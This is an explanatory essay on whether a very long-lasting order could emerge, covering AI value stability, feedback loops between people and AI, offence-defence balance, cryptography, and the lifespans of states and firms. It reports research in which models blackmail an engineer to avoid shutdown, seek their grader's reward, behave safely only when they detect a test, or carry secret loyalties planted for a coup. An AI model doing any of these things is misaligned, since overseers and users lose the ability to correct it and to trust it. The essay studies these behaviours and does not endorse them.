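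*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this training.

There is a theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking in more capable systems. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every kind of task, while a habit that scores well in one may be useless in the next. In the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If real training works the same way, training broad enough to produce AGI might favour reward-seeking unless developers counteract it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers find out whether real training does work this way.

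Stable values in AI systems would not guarantee a stable order. An AI official that wanted only its grader's approval could keep that goal for a million years, but it would serve the founders only while their rules determined its score. If a usurper took control of the grading, the official would serve the usurper instead.

### How firmly training can set values

The best evidence for lasting values comes from experiments on what developers teach AI models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

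| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

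The advice was the least like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much text about temptations like those in the test, and gave the best results on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained that way. A model can therefore do well on a familiar test and still have values that fail elsewhere.

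These values also depended on a detail as superficial as the AI's name. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model then falls back on what it learned about AI from its original training text, including science fiction. They partly changed this background by training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AI systems, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

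The improvement from such documents survived later reinforcement learning, and the permanence argument depends on this kind of persistence. But the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about badly behaved AI made a model less aligned in similar settings, but that the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, the model scored about the same whether the documents described well-behaved or badly behaved AI. OpenAI used a different model and different documents, so both results can be right. Early lessons may last when later training supports them and fade when that training is about something else.

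Reinforcement learning can also teach good character directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic situations. The models improved broadly across dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but found much weaker effects on two newer ones. They suspect their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

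AI systems can also retain bad lessons. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models can learn shortcuts, such as appearing safe only when a situation looks like a test. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove once learned, and a model's ordinary scores could stay the same or even improve. A developer who wanted to make a model's values permanent might therefore preserve a fault without noticing.

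### Repair and inheritance

A permanent order could tolerate some drift in values if its keepers could find and reverse it. AI systems can already do part of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training to correct ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the failures, but Anthropic notes that the researchers did not test whether the repairs would last through extensive training on other tasks.

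Inspectors may also be able to look for changes inside a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves traces in its internal activity, and that simple tools can use them to identify the subject. That would help expose a saboteur who secretly retrained a model for one purpose, but slow drift across thousands of varied tasks might not leave such clear traces.

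AI systems already help shape the values of other models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude wrote the advice that other versions of Claude learned from, then rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution better. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 as the writer because they could tell that the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to misbehaviour. But comparing models would not reveal a hidden fault that every available teacher shared.

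Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for in today's models will strongly influence much more powerful later ones, even though companies present their guidelines as provisional. If so, values could persist through path dependence, copied through a long series of successors without anyone storing an original. Each copy could also introduce small changes.

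In an informal experiment, Zhong (2026), *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after each answer. All 60 runs began with the same model, but they ended with somewhat different characters. Some versions claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another praised its own answers as perfect. A model this small shows little about AGI, but the experiment illustrates how quickly values can diverge when a system has no outside standard and each new version judges itself by its own values.

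### How people and AI could narrow each other's views

Values could also freeze across a whole population. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a feedback loop in which AI systems learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn from the people they have influenced. They define "lock-in" as a belief becoming entrenched and crowding out its alternatives, which is narrower than Finnveden and colleagues' definition.

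In their mathematical model, everyone tries to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and also consults an AI system, which combines everyone's opinions. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own opinions twice. With *N* − 1 people and one AI system, the group locks in a false belief if

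(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1,

where *λ*₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and *λ*₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

The left-hand side is the factor by which an echoed opinion grows each time it goes from people to the AI and back. At 0.9, echoes fade and the group finds the truth. At 1.1, they grow by 10% per round trip, so after 100 round trips an early opinion has about 14,000 times its original weight. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the echoes come to outweigh them. In all 15 of the researchers' simulations at 1.1, the group settled on a false answer.

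In the model, a group of 100 people locks in if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. That is a low threshold, but an AI system with more users may give each of them less weight. If it gave each of its 100 users a weight of 0.01, the group would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of people.

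The researchers next used a language model to simulate 100 people with opinions on four controversial subjects from an internet forum. The same model also played an expert who summarised everyone's views, and the simulated people then updated their own. Over 200 rounds, opinions converged near one extreme or the other on every subject. The simulation illustrates the process but is weak evidence about real people, who differ from one another far more than copies of one model do and also encounter new facts.

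One study of a year of ChatGPT conversations, about 838,000 from some 167,000 users, measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over time, variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5.

They also checked whether the trend turned downward whenever OpenAI replaced a model with a version trained on newer human data. On their main measure, this happened at all three replacements they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other influences, all six measures pointed toward less variety, but only two were statistically significant. The six measures drew on the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

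Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Messages to a chatbot may also become more alike because people have learned what it is good for, while their beliefs remain just as varied. The study gives a reason to watch for narrowing, but it doesn't show that anyone's values have frozen.

If views do narrow, the resulting order might not last longer. In *The sterile society*, Tan (2026) argues that competition to maximise simple indicators, such as clicks or citations, strips away the variety a society needs to adapt. Tan offers no new data, but the argument fits Manheim's warning about hidden fragility. A population that agrees on everything may have few internal conflicts but nobody prepared for a situation its shared beliefs rule out.

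### What would count as evidence over a million years?

Developers build today's AI systems to be useful, and they replace them often. The drift rates of particular models are therefore a poor guide to how constant a permanent institution could be if constancy were the main aim. The Price equation is more useful here because it applies to any system that selects among varied behaviours, whatever its designers want.

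The tests that found no drift are also much too short to show long-term stability. Each of the newer trading agents went 300 steps without drift, in ten runs of 30 steps. By a standard statistical rule, this is compatible with a true drift rate of up to about 1% per step. An AI judge that made one ruling a day would need a rate of about one in 500 million per ruling to have an even chance of lasting a million years without drift. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 1.6 billion trials without drift.

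AI systems could run that many trials in parallel. But a billion short trials show only how a new system behaves, not whether drift becomes more likely as it accumulates memories or meets situations nobody has simulated. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also pass every trial without being reliable.

A permanent institution doesn't need every system to be this constant, because others could correct the ones that drift. It is more useful to measure how much drift remains as safeguards are added. Suppose one system drifts in 1% of trials. If an independent reviewer misses 1% of those cases, drift should go uncorrected in 0.01% of trials. If the measured rate is 0.5%, the reviewer is missing half the cases, probably because the two systems share a flaw. It would be evidence for permanence if the rate kept falling with each new safeguard, including in unfamiliar situations,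 and evidence for fragility if it stopped falling.

Researchers could also test long chains of successors. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents trained on one task after another, using more than 100 training sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar environments. In a similar experiment, each model could train the next for 100 generations. If each generation lost 1% of the original values it inherited, only about 37% would remain at the end. Checking each successor against the stored original might prevent these losses from adding up. If they accumulated even with that check, the case for permanence would be much weaker.

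Testing whether the feedback loop between chatbots and their users narrows people's views requires experiments with people. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised trials, perhaps using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. One group could use a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, and another a chatbot that doesn't. If views narrowed only in the first group, and stayed narrow after people saw good evidence against them, the feedback loop would be the likely cause.

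## Does technology favour attackers, defenders or a single dominant power?

An order could still be overthrown by force even if its AI officials never changed their values. The risk depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. If defence is much easier, several powers can coexist for a very long time. If attack is easier, power may keep changing hands until one side has beaten all the others.

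An institution seeking dominance benefits if conquest is easy while it is gaining power and rebellion is hard afterwards. A technology's effect also depends on whether attackers want to seize something or only destroy it. Nuclear weapons made cities easy to destroy but did not make them easier to govern. A cheap weapon of that kind, like those in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, would threaten every political order without helping anyone build an empire.

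### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the amount an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defence often changes as both sides spend more. Some writers assume that it is fixed, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, $6 million would overcome one that cost $2 million. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and of cyberattacks, growth in spending favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

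A defender with a small budget leaves gaps, which a richer attacker is better able to find and exploit. The gaps disappear once the defender can cover everything, so a wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

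Suppose a piece of software has ten serious flaws, and an attacker and a defender have the same chance of finding each one. The defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has at least one unfixed flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

As tools for finding flaws improve, the program first becomes much less safe and then much safer. The defender's eventual advantage depends on users installing the fixes. If they install only 90% of them, the attacker still has a 65% chance of finding a way in, even when both sides find every flaw.

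Garfinkel and Dafoe think this pattern could apply to defence against swarms of drones but probably not to missile defence. For nuclear missiles, the number of hits matters far more than the percentage. If each missile meets one interceptor that works 90% of the time, a tenth of the missiles get through on average, however much both sides spend. That is one hit from ten missiles, but a hundred from a thousand.

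A new invention can also allow an attack that defenders never had to guard against before, as aircraft did by flying over walls. A complete defence would therefore be permanent only if invention stopped or the defender could always adapt in time.

The period before defenders catch up could be the most dangerous. Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a model of two states to argue that they are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they must pay for large armies to deter each other and any war they do fight is large. With a very high offensive advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and cheaper, though it can still end the existing order.

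### Would the first owners of the stars keep them?

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that star systems may be defence-dominant, meaning that they are much easier to hold than to take. If so, he argues, whoever first gets them could keep them indefinitely. If settlers can claim whatever they reach, the groups with the most power when settlement begins will control nearly all resources from then on. The richest groups will control them instead if a government auctions the systems.

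The division could also happen soon after AI starts to speed up technology. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other galaxy they could reach. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival.

The first group to launch might not arrive first. A craft travelling at 99% of the speed of light takes about 1,010 years to reach a star 1,000 light-years away. One travelling at 99.9% takes 1,001 years, so it could leave nine years later and still arrive first. The group with the best spacecraft would therefore have the advantage. Even a group that arrived first might be easy to displace if it had only just landed.

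Distance gives defenders an advantage because they have a whole star's energy, while attackers have to bring their forces across light-years. But distance doesn't guarantee much warning. An object launched from ten light-years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about 37 days after the light from its launch, while at 10% the defenders would have 90 years to prepare.

The more unequally star systems are first divided among owners, the larger the defensive advantage must be to preserve that division. If attackers need three times the defender's resources, an alliance of four systems can conquer a single one, then use its resources against the next. If one group owns a million systems and another owns one, a three-to-one advantage won't protect the smaller group unless distance prevents the larger one from combining its forces. MacAskill claims only that persistent defence-dominance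 is plausible, and nobody has tested it.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib doubt that the first division would last even in peace. They note that Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever values them most, and an owner who hoards a resource gives others a reason to invent substitutes.

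This argument is good on who will use the stars but weaker on who will be rich. An owner who sells a star system gets something valuable in return, so a large early fortune can last even if the assets in it change many times. Stars may also be harder to replace than Standard Oil's products were. Companies that wanted to avoid Standard Oil could drill elsewhere or use another fuel, but a civilization that needs ever more matter and energy has nowhere else to get them once others own every star it can reach. MacAskill allows for trade and claims only that the first division would strongly influence the final one.

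Even a perfect defence against invasion wouldn't protect the owners from a coup, a change of values or a hostile message that corrupts their computers. Defence-dominance in space would help borders last, but what happened inside them would depend on the factors discussed in earlier sections.

### How a small lead could grow

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson considers whether a country could become dominant by growing faster than everyone else, without conquering anyone.

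At ordinary growth rates, one country would need centuries to outgrow the rest of the world so far that it produced nearly everything. If it started with a quarter of the world's output and gained 2% a year on all the others combined, it would take about 290 years to reach 99%. If AI raised the gain to 30% a year, it would take about 22 years.

A lead can also grow when the follower does the same thing as the leader, but later. Suppose two countries follow the same path three months apart. If output doubles every 12 months, the leader always produces about 1.2 times as much as the follower. But AI that improves AI might make each doubling faster than the one before, and that ratio would then grow. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before.

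| Doublings the leader has completed | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 3.3 times |
| 15 | 16 times |
| 20 | 180 times |

This is why MacAskill thinks even a small lead could soon become decisive, and expects one country or alliance to end up far more powerful than all others.

By the twentieth doubling, however, output would be doubling about every four days. No economy that depends on factories and power stations could keep that up, so growth must eventually slow. If the leader reached a limit after 15 doublings, the follower would reach the same limit three months later and the gap would close. The follower might catch up sooner by stealing or copying the leader's technology. A temporary lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it in time, for example to disarm its rivals or to claim resources permanently.

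Economic superiority doesn't automatically bring military superiority. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make attacking it very dangerous. Even a country with 99% of the world's output would need a reliable defence against such weapons before its military superiority was uncontested.

### Seizing power from inside

A small group could also take over a country that is already powerful. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could make this easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with personally loyal AI systems. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government and the army later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

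In each case the plotters would need far fewer human allies than in past coups. A coup in a country with no special lead would produce only a national dictatorship, but in a country that was outgrowing the rest, it could give a handful of people control of a future dominant institution.

Goldstein and Salib reply that no entity has ever met the definition of a dominant institution, and that whether one emerges depends on institutions rather than technology. History partly supports them. From 1945 until the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it had roughly half the world's industrial output. It didn't conquer the world. Voters, allies and tired soldiers would all have made a war of conquest difficult, even with the bomb.

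But the same example suggests that technology and institutions are hard to separate. Occupying the Soviet Union would have taken millions of soldiers willing to go there. An army of machines would remove that obstacle, and with it much of the influence voters and soldiers had over the decision. The absence of any dominant institution so far is also weak evidence about a world with AGI, because every earlier ruler needed human supporters. Institutions probably matter most before AI replaces those supporters, while people who object to a takeover can still refuse to take part.

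MacAskill adds that fast progress would give rulers a reason to tighten control even if they did not want to rule forever, because new weapons and highly persuasive ideologies could appear in quick succession.

### What AI has done for attackers so far

Cybersecurity is the one area where attackers and defenders both already use capable AI on a large scale. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the letter also described a "defenders' window", because AI was helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years.

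By autumn those fixes were arriving in large numbers. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the developers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

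Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier.

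The main problem was therefore that known weaknesses went unfixed, as when users in the calculation above install only 90% of the fixes. AI makes this more dangerous, because a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now give an attacker a way in within minutes.

David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. This is probably because an attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, whereas a hospital can't let its own agent crash the hospital's computers.

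These findings fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which attackers gain first, but they don't show that defenders will gain later. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* forecasts a wave of fixes for decades of neglected problems. Defenders may gain the advantage if those fixes leave most systems with few flaws, but that may never happen if AI-written software adds new flaws as fast as old ones are fixed.

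### Replacing the internet's locks

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated before exchange secrets and check each other's identity. It relies on mathematical problems that seem too hard for any attacker to solve, although in most cases nobody has proved that they are.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. The companies had told the US government, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms that rely on different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum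 computers.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged those responsible for the country's most sensitive systems to move to the new algorithms immediately. Outsiders tried to guess why. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency had already preferred the same alternatives in its earlier guidance.

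Replacing the old algorithms takes a lot of work, and the deadlines vary. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organisations have to list every place where they use public-key cryptography, update the systems that issue and check digital identities, and decide what to do with equipment that they can't update.

| Who must switch, or plans to | By when |
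|---|---|
| Suppliers of new US national security systems | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal government | 2030, moved forward from 2035 |

A few large companies can do much of this work for everyone else. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two AI companies in supporting a faster change. Water companies and other operators with old equipment and few specialists will find the change harder.

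Organisations that switch late to post-quantum encryption can't fully repair the damage. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 25 years, the hospital switches at the end of 2030, and attackers learn to read the old encryption in 2035. Any records they intercepted between 2010 and 2030 would still be sensitive. Switching in 2027 would have protected the last few years of records, but nothing could protect those already intercepted.

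Some property has nobody who can protect it. Tsai also quotes a report that four Bitcoin wallets, untouched since the currency's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to a more secure kind of address within hours of the warning. Coins whose owners have died or lost their keys can't be moved this way, so they will stay at the less secure addresses unless Bitcoin's users change the rules.

Post-quantum algorithms need testing too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model had helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No working system was affected. Shortly before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of the official post-quantum standards. Anthropic found no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident" in that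 mathematics over the long run. Otto linked this research to the NSA's push, but according to the joint statement, the newly found weaknesses are unrelated to that push. Hurst concludes that organisations should make sure they can change algorithms again without an outage.

The cryptographer Matthew Green is more hopeful. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he calls this the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its cryptographic algorithms. New algorithms that survive AI attacks would deserve more trust. This optimism would be wrong if AI undermined every hard problem that public-key cryptography could use.

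An order meant to last a million years might have to replace its cryptography many times. If it did so every 30 years, and each replacement had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing disastrously, it would have only about a 4% chance of getting through all of them.

A dominant institution might escape this cycle. If two parties share a random key as long as their message and use it only once, no mathematical discovery can help an outsider read the message. Delivering such keys by hand is impractical for billions of online shoppers, but an institution could do it for the links between its most important computers. An open society would then have to do more than a closed one to maintain its encryption, because its members need to deal securely with people they have never met.

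### Why different domains may give different answers

*Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises Maxwell Tabarrok's argument that attack and defence have both improved enormously in cybersecurity and biology over the last century without much change in the balance between them. He predicts that the same may be true of AI. Part of the debate concerns a long-run graph of deaths in conflict, which shows no clear trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance, because they could be low either when defence is strong or when those who could attack don't want to.

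In cybersecurity, defenders can copy a fix to every computer within hours, and engineers can sometimes prove that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw. If attacks on fully updated systems became rarer while both sides' AI improved, and each new search of the same software found fewer serious flaws, that would be good evidence for a lasting defensive advantage. A steady supply of new flaws, or fixes that kept arriving too late, would be evidence against it.

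Nobody can update human bodies so easily. An epidemic that began with 100 cases and doubled every four days could infect more than three billion people in the 100 days before a vaccine was ready. If clean indoor air and protective equipment lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, there would be about 3,200 cases by then. It is therefore useful to measure how soon monitoring detects an unfamiliar disease and how well general protections work before the disease is identified. A long period without biological attacks would be weaker evidence, since one successful attack could be enough to end an order.

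In conventional war, attackers usually have to capture and hold ground, and defenders can cover it more thoroughly as machines get cheaper. Governments could learn a lot from what each side spends to gain or hold a kilometre, especially if they compared areas with few drones and areas with many. But a result from one war might not apply after the next invention, and cheap drones that help defenders at the front may also help attackers strike distant power stations.

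Satellites near Earth may be easier to destroy than to defend, because they follow predictable paths and have little protection, but distance could protect whole star systems from attack. Engineers can study the threat to satellites with existing technology. To judge how well star systems could be defended, they would have to know what the best weapons and defences will be once invention has largely stopped, and the first settlers may divide up the stars long before anyone finds out.

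## What the record of states, constitutions and firms shows

Researchers can't yet observe how an order run by AGI ages, but they can date when many states, constitutions and companies began and ended. The hazard rate, or the yearly chance that a surviving institution ends, should fall with age if institutions entrench themselves, rise if they decay, and stay level if they mostly end through bad luck. In the last case, a state that has lasted 500 years should be no safer than one that has lasted five.

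A falling curve is weaker evidence of entrenchment than it seems. Suppose half of all new states have a 10% chance of ending each year, the other half have a 1% chance, and these risks never change. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 30 years nearly all the fragile states have gone and the average is about 1.5%, although no state has become any safer. This sorting always pulls the curve down, so a rising curve is better evidence that institutions weaken with age.

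### Do states weaken with age?

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries or so, then levelled off. The pattern was much the same in Europe, the Americas and China. The study covered 324 states, according to Washington State University, where one of the researchers works. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that a second database, with 291 polities, gave a similar result.

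Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity. Start and end dates alone can't show which of these matter. Archaeology offers some hints, because a weakening society may recover more slowly from each shock, as a ball rolls back more slowly when its valley gets shallower. The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the one before.

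Other researchers have found that an empire's risk of ending doesn't depend on its age. Samuel Arbesman concluded this in 2011 from 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600, and Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same for 168 empires from the last five thousand years. The 168 empires lasted 298 years on average. If their risk was constant, half of them should have lasted more than about 207 years, and the actual median was 210. A constant risk also means that an empire of any age had about a 0.34% chance of ending each year.

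Smaller studies also disagree about whether the risk of collapse rises with age. Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* finds that it did for civilizations. One of Scheffer's co-authors says that Chinese dynasties lasted at most about 300 years, which also suggests a rising risk. But a study of 22 Chinese dynasties found that their lifetimes followed a power law, which implies that the risk falls as a dynasty ages.

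Estimates of how long states last depend heavily on what counts as an end. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the database behind the 324 states. In that database, an end can be a complete collapse, a change in the form of government (as when the Roman Republic became an empire), or only a new ruling elite. Ciliberti's data treat Rome and Byzantium as one long empire but count every Chinese dynasty separately.

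Some of Kemp's choices could make the risk appear to rise with a state's age even if it didn't. He counted a state only if its institutions could work without the ruler's charisma, which leaves out states that fell apart when their founder died. States that lasted only a few years also leave fewer records. Both effects make young states look safer than they were. Kemp also excluded 30 polities whose status or dates were disputed, including Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived entries in Ciliberti's data. Excluding long-lived states makes old ones look more fragile.

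The rising curve may still be real, but it needs testing against these choices. In both of the larger studies, states did not become safer with age, which counts against the view that power entrenches itself simply by lasting.

### Constitutions and companies

Constitutions seem to become more durable as they age. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to record every constitution of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. Of the 792 they counted, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been formally suspended and 192 were still in force. They estimate that more than half of constitutions end within 20 years, but that the risk generally declines with age.

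I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) gives a more detailed curve from the same researchers' later book. A constitution's risk of ending rises until it is about 15 years old, when it reaches roughly 2.7% a year, and then falls to about 2% by age 50. These percentages look too low. Even at a constant 2.7% a year, about 58% of constitutions would reach age 20, but the earlier paper estimates that fewer than half do. The pattern of rising and then falling risk is therefore more informative than the percentages.

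The decline could be due to sorting, with constitutions that suit their countries badly being replaced early. Norwegian marriages follow a similar curve, with the risk of divorce peaking at about six years, presumably because badly matched couples tend to part early. Elkins and colleagues also suggest that a constitution can "crystallize" as people get used to its rules and learn to recognise when a leader breaks them. They argue that the main threat is a president or prime minister who wants more power than the constitution allows. Getúlio Vargas, for example, was barred from re-election by Brazil's 1934 constitution and declared it void in 1937. Elkins and colleagues found that wars and other crises make replacement more likely, while public approval at the start and an easy amendment procedure make it less likely.

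Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and dead when it stopped reporting them. A company's chance of dying was about the same at every age, apart from a somewhat safer first few years, and half of all companies disappeared within roughly a decade. Hanson's account of rot suggests that the risk should rise with age, but these companies didn't show that pattern.

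Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of these deaths, and bankruptcies and liquidations for only 8%, so most were not failures. A company that merges may keep its staff, factories and customers under another name.

If companies faced the same risk of dying at every age, very old ones would hardly exist. Daepp and colleagues calculate that, at a risk of 10% a year, about 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Their typical half-life of ten years implies a risk of about 7%, at which nearly 100,000 would reach 100 and about 95 would reach 200. Even then, probably none would reach 300, yet the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, founded in 578, survived until 2006. Some companies must be far safer than average, but sixty years of data are too few to estimate how safe.

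### Regimes and their rulers

Autocratic regimes' risk of falling doesn't follow a single curve either. *Cliophysics*, a survival study of political systems in Africa, found a U-shaped risk in some countries and differently shaped curves in others. In the U-shaped cases, a new regime faces unrest, then a quieter period of roughly constant risk, and finally a growing risk as it loses legitimacy. The paper suggests that ageing autocracies respond by strengthening repression. More than 70% of the countries with the U-shaped curve scored as seriously or extremely fragile on an index of state effectiveness and legitimacy.

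A regime can also age differently from its rulers, so how long leaders last is a poor guide to how long their system lasts. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. An emperor who had reigned for 20 years was no more likely to lose the throne in the next year than a new one. Yet the emperors' dynasties may have grown weaker with age.

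### Why institutions get harder to leave

In 1985 the economist Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard to explain how an early accident can have lasting effects. Typists learned the layout that offices used, which gave offices more reason to buy it, and this continued even after the mechanical problems of early typewriters had disappeared. Economists still dispute whether QWERTY is worse than its rivals, but the mechanism doesn't depend on its being worse.

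W. Brian Arthur, another economist, identified four sources of such "increasing returns". A technology may be expensive to set up, so people keep using it once they have paid. Users get better at it with practice. It may be more useful when others use it too, and people may adopt it because they expect it to become dominant.

A simple model starts with an urn holding one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, red's share rises from a half to two-thirds. After a thousand draws, one more ball changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share could settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending largely on the first few draws.

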